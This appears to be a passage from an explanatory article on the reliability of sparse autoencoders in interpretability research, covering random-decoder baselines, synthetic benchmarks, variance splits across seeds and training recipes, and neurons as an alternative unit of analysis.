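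A larger dictionary also helps random directions reconstruct activations. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given activation typically has a similarity of about 0.09, so it can account for 0.09², or 0.8%, of the squared length. After 160 steps, each choosing the best direction for what remains, about $(1-0.008)^{160}$, or 28%, would be left. A search that picks directions one at a time could therefore explain roughly 70% of the variance with directions that contain no information about the network. The frozen decoder explained only 43% when its directions were uniformly random, because an SAE's encoder has to choose all its latents at once. The 57% in the table comes from random directions weighted toward those in which Gemma's activations vary most, so that decoder did contain some information about the network.

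### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder supplies the most striking results, so it matters how random it really is. Let $u$ be a latent's random starting direction and $v$ any direction at right angles to it. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

has length 1 and stays within the limit, but has a similarity of 0.6 to $v$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move about 29 times as close to a chosen target as chance would put it.

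For any particular target, some latent starts closer to it than that. If the closest one starts at a similarity of 0.09, it can reach 0.67, just under the usual matching threshold of 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of lying within the range of any soft-frozen direction. The calculation correctly shows that the soft-frozen SAE can't contain the feature's own direction. But the SAE's directions could still be informative, because a latent can include a large part of the feature without matching it exactly.

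The random part does interfere with editing. When a latent with the direction above adds the target at strength 1, it also adds its random start at strength 1.33. But several latents can share a target. Changing them together adds up their shared parts, while their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The editing test can do this because it selects any set of latents that works.

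The ablations fit this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues tried two tighter limits on the same layer, and the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions is the extreme case:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a target at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
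| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But even the 0.95 limit allows a similarity to the target of 15 times the chance level. The large change comes when the directions are frozen completely. Letting each one turn by just 18 degrees instead raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and recovers about three quarters of the editing score lost by freezing.

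So the decoder can get most of the benefit of training while staying within a small angle of its random start. This is compatible with the lazy training that Korznikov and colleagues suspect, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a small change in angle can hold a lot of learned information. They did not test looser limits, and no published reply appears to have examined the learned part separately. One could do this by subtracting each direction's starting component and checking whether the remainder matches the dictionary of a fully trained SAE, or of a soft-frozen SAE with another seed.

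Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the data support that narrower conclusion. An SAE that can't contain the network's exact directions can still score well on interpretability and editing, so a high score on either doesn't show that an SAE has recovered those directions.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

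Synthetic data allow a direct test of whether SAEs recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created two versions of artificial activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. In the simpler version, all features were equally common. In the version described earlier, some were far more common than others, and the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, far more than the other SAEs did.

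The gap was even larger in the simpler version. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though those three still explained about 67% of the variance. Only three of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any BatchTopK latent. In the version with unequal frequencies, all four kinds of SAE found mainly the most common features.

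These results provide little evidence about how often good reconstruction hides a wrong dictionary in language models, because the artificial features interfere with one another so strongly. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1. Along the direction of an inactive feature, the overlaps with those 20 add up to a random reading with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will therefore read above 1 by chance, and 1 is the typical reading of an active feature. A simple encoder would have trouble picking out the right 20 even if it had the correct direction for every feature.

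Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Features fire on anywhere from about 0.05% to 40% of inputs. Two thirds of them belong to trees, in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does, and no two children of the same parent fire together. The whole set also has weaker correlations. By the same calculation as before, interference has a standard deviation of only about 0.21 times the strength of a typical feature, so an inactive feature would rarely look like an active one.

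The SAEs had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and each latent was tested as a detector of the feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer true cases but fire more often when their feature was absent.

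Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, since the data satisfy the assumption that features are directions. That follows for this benchmark, but the small dictionary is part of the problem because it encourages latents to mix features. The classifiers also had labels and individually tuned thresholds, so the gap between them and the SAEs doesn't measure how much a better unsupervised method could improve on the SAEs.

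Reconstruction can be a misleading measure of how well an SAE recovers the true features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their latents matched the true features less well. They select latents one at a time, which apparently lets them use accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

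### Why TopK can recover features well and still be unstable

TopK was among the least stable types across seeds on real activations, but it is not unstable on all data. If two runs on the simple data each recover 99.9% of the same features, they must agree almost perfectly with each other.

The difference probably depends on whether the data have a single best sparse description. In the simple test, the features were independent and equally common, their directions were unrelated, and the dictionary had exactly one latent for each. Under these conditions, few other dictionaries can fit the data well with a strict limit on active latents, which is how Korznikov and colleagues explain TopK's result. Real activations probably break several of these conditions, so that multiple dictionaries fit about equally well. An L1 penalty can still favor one of them, which makes L1 SAEs more reproducible,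 but the favored dictionary isn't necessarily the correct one.

On the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK failed only on the features that shared a plane.

This explanation doesn't account for BatchTopK. It recovered almost nothing on the simple synthetic data, while the other rule recovered almost everything, even though the two had nearly identical stability and reconstruction on GPT-2. BatchTopK also learned the correct features in earlier tests on much smaller artificial data. Its failure here may depend on the heavy interference or on another part of the recipe, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

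Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive with trained ones on Gemma, and took this as a sign that TopK's good recovery is specific to the synthetic setup. That conclusion goes too far, because these tests can't show whether an SAE has recovered the right features.

### How far synthetic results carry over

The ranking of SAE types changes even when the synthetic data stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent:

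| SAE type | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it did best in the benchmark's own paper, which didn't include plain TopK. The two groups used different recipes and scores. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data and given Matryoshka its own auxiliary loss. A result like "Matryoshka recovers features best" therefore applies to a particular recipe, even when the true features are known.

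The results also depend on the features themselves. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made activation strengths vary much more, standard L1 SAEs learned the true directions more accurately than any other type they tested. Nobody knows which setting is closest to a language model. The benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, including the poor reconstruction but good probing results of Matryoshka SAEs. This makes it more credible for comparing designs, but different sets of features could produce the same patterns. The benchmark also leaves out concepts that lie along curves, like the days of the week.

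Realistic data can be easier for an SAE than simple synthetic data in some respects, though correlations make recovery harder. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder than their simple setup. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly treat SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard, reasoning that an SAE that fails when features really are sparse directions is unlikely to work on a real network. But features overlap more in the simple setup, where a typical feature's similarity to its closest neighbor is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that even a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap only about as much as those in SynthSAEBench. If that estimate is roughly right, an SAE could fail the simpler test because of interference that wouldn't occur in the language model.

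## How can a researcher separate the network's properties from the tool's?

A researcher can vary the network, the tool's training recipe and the random seed in one experiment and see which changes the finding. If the finding changes mostly with the recipe, it is at least partly a product of the tool. The experiment can't detect an error that all its recipes share, so the researcher also needs a measurement that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder.

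### A crossed experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. State the finding as a number, along with the value that would refute it.
2. Get several copies of the network, each trained from its own seed.
3. Choose several recipes that a competent researcher could defend.
4. For every pair of network and recipe, train several SAEs, each with a fresh seed.
5. Compute the number for every SAE in the same way.

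A measurement used to compare separately trained networks shouldn't refer to particular directions, because the networks don't share coordinates. One measurement that would work is the share of words in a fixed list that make a latent fire. Fresh random seeds prevent the kind of false agreement that a shared initialization may have caused in Gemma Scope.

Training copies of a network is expensive, but some already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite of open language models, which gives ten copies trained with different random seeds at each of five sizes. Language modeling was largely stable across them. A finding that appears in all ten copies doesn't depend on one training run, but it could still come from their shared architecture or training text.

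For network $n$, recipe $r$ and seed $s$, the result splits into

$$y_{nrs} = \mu + N_n + R_r + (NR)_{nr} + \varepsilon_{nrs}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $N_n$ is the effect of the network and $R_r$ is the effect of the recipe. The interaction $(NR)_{nr}$ is the difference between a recipe's effect on one network and its average effect across networks. The last term, $\varepsilon_{nrs}$, is the effect of the seed. It also includes any interaction between the seed and the network or recipe, because each seed is used in only one run.

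### An example with invented figures

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE's best latent for "starts with S" and sees that it fires on about 63% of the S words in a fixed list. The researcher concludes that the network represents the first letter of fewer than two thirds of these words. A crossed experiment with three networks, three recipes and three seeds then gives these invented percentages, averaged over seeds:

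| Recipe | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide dictionary, low L0 | 63 | 62 | 55 | 60 |
| B: wide dictionary, higher L0 | 85 | 78 | 77 | 80 |
| C: narrow dictionary, higher L0 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Average | 80 | 77 | 74 | 77 |

Changing the seed has little effect. Recipe A on network 1 gives 62, 62 and 65, and the other cells vary by the same amounts around their averages. All nine SAEs trained with recipe A support the conclusion, while all 18 trained with the other recipes contradict it. The conclusion would therefore hold up in a replication with new seeds, or even new networks, as long as the replication used recipe A.

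The first part of the variance comes from the seeds, and it is 3 within each cell. The interaction is how far each cell differs from the value expected from its row and column averages. Recipe A on network 3 should give 60 + 74 − 77 = 57 but gives 55, a difference of −2. The nine squared differences add up to 24, and dividing by the four degrees of freedom gives 6. Each cell averages three seeds, so seed noise accounts for 3/3 = 1 of that 6.

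The three network averages have a variance of 9, and the three recipe averages have a variance of 247. Each average combines three cells, so noise from the interaction and the seeds contributes 6/3 = 2 to each variance.

| Source | Observed | Noise | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 247 | 2 | 245 | 94% |
| Network | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3% |
| Network and recipe together | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2% |
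| Seed | 3 | – | 3 | 1% |

If we treat the networks and recipes as samples from larger groups, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{245}{3} + \frac{7}{3} + \frac{5}{9} + \frac{3}{27} \approx 84.7,$$

so its standard error is 9.2 percentage points. Training 300 seeds per cell instead of three would shrink only the last term and leave the standard error at 9.2. A researcher who used recipe A on network 1 with three seeds would report a standard error of 1.

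The 94% applies only to these three recipes because they weren't a random sample of all possible recipes. Three recipes also give only a very rough estimate of variance. Even with normally distributed effects, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from three values runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate.

If the network accounts for a large share of the variance, that would mean the finding is real but differs between training runs of the network. A large interaction between recipe and network could arise if a recipe works only on networks with a small mean activation. If all four variances are small, either the finding is robust or all the recipes make the same error.

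The split also doesn't show which recipe is right, because recipes B and C might make the latent fire on words where the network doesn't represent the first letter.

### Variance splits on real SAEs

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran part of this design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The experiment used four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds per variant and nine snapshots from each training run. It covered 34 scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. This is how the variance splits for four of them:

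| Score | Variant | Seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Automatic interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 5% about a fifth of the time and 20% less than once in a thousand. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%. On the last test in the table, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so a team that trained each variant once would probably have mistaken a lucky seed for an improvement.

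Chanin notes that three seeds is the minimum for such a split, so the individual shares are imprecise. The variants were also very similar, so this is weak evidence about the effect of larger changes to the recipe.

The measurement itself adds variation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied scores that test a language model's descriptions of latents. They varied the text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in all four scores than the type of SAE did, on both networks. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

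Average scores hid much of this. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as they would by chance. This matters most to researchers who pick a few high-scoring latents to study.

Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents. A low share can mean that the test is noisy or that the latents are all about equally interpretable. In a crossed experiment, a researcher can reduce the noise by averaging several draws for each SAE, and can treat the choice of text as another factor.

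### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, statisticians run a study under many defensible combinations of choices. The method grew out of a problem in psychology, where researchers who didn't disclose their choices could present almost anything as statistically significant.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that there is no "correct" multiverse, and that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. With SAEs, adding a training recipe that leaves most latents dead could make a sound finding look fragile. The researcher should therefore justify each recipe before seeing its results.

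Variance shares are averages, so they can also miss a choice that does harm only in rare combinations with others. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) offers a method for measuring how much each choice matters, alone and with others, and includes a worst-case analysis to look for these rare harmful combinations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the approach to circuit discovery, which looks for the small part of a network that carries out a task. Here GPT-2 small had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. About half produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behavior happens and how many components it involves.

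If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two of them lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The result was 73%. The most common statement, for 41% of the circuits, was that the behavior occurs in the early layers, and the next most common, for 28%, was that it occurs in the late layers.

Mahale then held one choice fixed at a time. Fixing the seed lowered $F$ by less than 0.001, while fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered it by 0.14. This shows on real data that a result can vary little with the seed and a lot with the method. The seed here only selects the example sentences, so this is not evidence about SAE seeds.

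The 73% figure overstates how much the settings disagree about location, because they also produced circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the layer named in the statement still differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often, 38% of the time, so the method's results are not just chance. The study covers only one network and one task.

It also shows why a researcher has to choose which number to analyze before splitting its variance. The metric had the largest effect on the final statement but explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. The settings that explained most of the variation in size had little effect on the statement. A researcher who wanted a consistent statement but split the variance in circuit size would standardize those settings instead of the metric.

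### Interpretability results as statistical estimates

If a method's output varies this much, it makes sense to treat it as an estimate with an error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, do this for circuits. They distinguish variation due to a limited sample of inputs from variation due to the method's settings. To measure the first, they resampled the original dataset 100 times and reran the whole search on each new dataset. Circuits were unstable under nearly every change they tried. Even the exact causal effect of a single connection varied widely between inputs, so part of the instability was present before any approximation.

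*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to other methods, including SAEs. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that responded to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong:

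- Estimation error, where the result varies with the seed, data or settings.
- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly. An SAE that has to describe a curved concept with straight directions may be an example.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the paper claims, such as treating a concept that a classifier can read from the activations as one that the network computes.

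More seeds help only with estimation error. Other recipes can reveal non-identifiability, because each may produce a different explanation, but they can't remove it. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of an arbitrary one.

It also recommends comparing results with random controls that take little compute, such as shuffled labels or a network with one block of weights reset. Twenty controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. It suggests randomly rotating the activations as well, but this is a poor control if the researcher then retrains the SAE. The reconstruction error and sparsity penalty don't change if the dictionary rotates too, so the new SAE should do about as well as the old one.

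### What each check can and can't do

| Check | What it rules out | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | A lucky draw of starting weights or data order | Errors that the recipe makes every time | One SAE per seed |
| Other recipes | Errors specific to one recipe | Errors that all the recipes share | Several SAEs per recipe, plus tuning |
| Random network | A score that the text and architecture alone can produce | Whether a particular latent is real | A new SAE, but no network training |
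| Randomized tool | A test that a largely untrained SAE can pass | Which latents of the trained SAE are right | One SAE per randomized part |
| Synthetic truth | A recipe that fails even on suitable data | Whether the network resembles that data | Many SAEs, but usually small ones |
| Measurement on raw activations | A concept or gap that the SAE created | Concepts nobody thought to test, and whether the network uses them | Labeled examples and a simple classifier |
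| Causal intervention | A direction with no effect on the output | Whether the direction is one of the network's own units | Extra runs of the network |

The first five checks all depend on training SAEs, so all but the test on synthetic data can miss an error common to SAEs, such as absorption. A measurement on the raw activations has errors too, but they don't come from a sparsity penalty or a dictionary size. If an SAE and a method with different weaknesses give the same answer, a shared mistake is much less likely.

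In the invented example, suppose a linear classifier trained on each network's activations detects "starts with S" on 95% of the S words, including most of those where recipe A's latent is off. Then the activations contain the information, and the gap comes from the SAE. Researchers should test the classifier on words it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it could memorize the vectors of individual words and succeed even on a network with random weights.

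The classifier shows what the activations contain, but the network may not use all of it. A researcher can test for use by intervening, for example by removing the classifier's direction from the activations and checking whether the network can still give the word's first letter. The researcher also has to know which concept to look for, so the classifier can't replace the SAE for discovering unexpected concepts.

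### Why a causal effect isn't enough

Many directions can have the same effect on the output. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two entries of the activation. Adding 2 to either entry raises the sum by 2. An SAE with a latent along (1, 0) and another with a latent along (0, 1) would both pass the same steering test, although their directions are at right angles.

Adding a random direction to a network's activations can also produce the expected change in output. If an output depends on one direction in 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, to it. Adding the random direction about 28 times as strongly would therefore change the output as much as adding the direction it depends on, although it would also disturb much else. Researchers should compare the effect of adding a latent's direction with that of adding random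 directions at equal strength, and check that unrelated outputs stay the same.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks with several pathways that can each produce the same behavior. If a researcher removes one, another may compensate, so the output hardly changes even though the network was using the first pathway. The paper adds that a high causal score for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one.

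A causal test is most convincing when the researcher has already chosen the direction by measuring the raw activations, rather than picking whichever latent happens to have the desired effect.

### Working with neurons instead

Researchers can also bypass the tool by studying the network's own neurons. Neurons have no dictionary size, sparsity penalty or SAE seed, and each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued for this approach in October 2026, as did Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, in November.

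*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

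In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Each neuron in a fine-tuned model also has an exact counterpart in the base model, so a researcher can compare the two directly, without the shared dictionary that caused the false differences in crosscoders. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

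These results make neurons a serious alternative, at least in the layers that have them. But several of the analyst's choices remain.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. In the Qwen model, Goodfire had kept 7.8% of the experts' neurons and left an always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. So whether neurons look sparse depends partly on whether one reports their share or their number.

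Cammarata notes that the estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as a single thing. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs. The analysis looked only at earlier words, so it missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

**How to read the output.** Shone and Dunlap use a J-lens to interpret the vector that a neuron adds. To make this lens, one nudges the activations at one layer, records how the final layer responds, and averages over many positions and prompts (Elie, *J-space, open models*). Averaging needs no random starting weights or sparsity penalty, so making a J-lens involves fewer choices than training an SAE. But the lens depends on the prompts, and a different set could change what a neuron appears to contribute. Neuronpedia,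 an interpretability website, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

The findings may depend on who or what selects and describes the neurons. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons, and agents wrote Goodfire's descriptions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts that independently tested the same hypothesis on the same data reached widely varying conclusions, and changing the language model or its assigned persona shifted the results. The datasets did not involve neurons, so this shows only that the problem could arise here.

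Choosing neurons as the unit is itself an assumption. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. A crossed experiment can help here too, with the researcher varying the text, the cutoff for weak activations, the lens and the agent instead of the recipes and SAE seeds.

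### The least a paper should report

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting four things together: reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to chance, agreement between activations on new text, and a test against known features or a downstream task. A paper that makes a claim about the network, and not only about its SAE, should also include:

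- The full recipe, including schedules, repairs for dead latents, starting weights and seeds, and the number of other recipes that the researchers tried.
- The finding as a number, with the result of every run. Three seeds and two recipes are a reasonable minimum, preferably recipes that tend to make opposite errors.
- The same number from a suitable control, such as a random network.
- One measurement on the raw activations and one intervention, with random directions for comparison.

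Van der Ben and colleagues ask papers that rely on automatic descriptions to report the text, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. If a paper matches latents between seeds, researchers can test whether removing either latent has the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suggests saving computation by first comparing the effects within the layer, then running the full test only on the pairs that look promising.

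Few teams can retrain an SAE with 34 million latents several times. The rest could run the crossed experiment on smaller SAEs and use the large one for the checks that need no retraining. Exploratory work can reasonably do less, since its purpose is to produce hypotheses for others to test.

### Does the decomposition have to be unique?

One objection is that all this demands too much, because a description can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose see SAEs this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, and holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But it argues that once researchers have chosen a question, the kind of explanation they will accept and a measure of error, how well an explanation does is a fact about the network. A useful tool therefore still needs controls and error bars.

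Whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Steering a model with a latent only requires the latent to work. A claim about a region of activation space can hold even if the latents inside it change from run to run, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable latents. Claims about how many concepts a network has, which ones fine-tuning created or which ones are missing are much harder to support, because another equally good dictionary could give a different answer. In the invented example, recipe A's latent might be a good detector for the words on which it fires, but its failure to fire on the other 37% would reveal little about the network.
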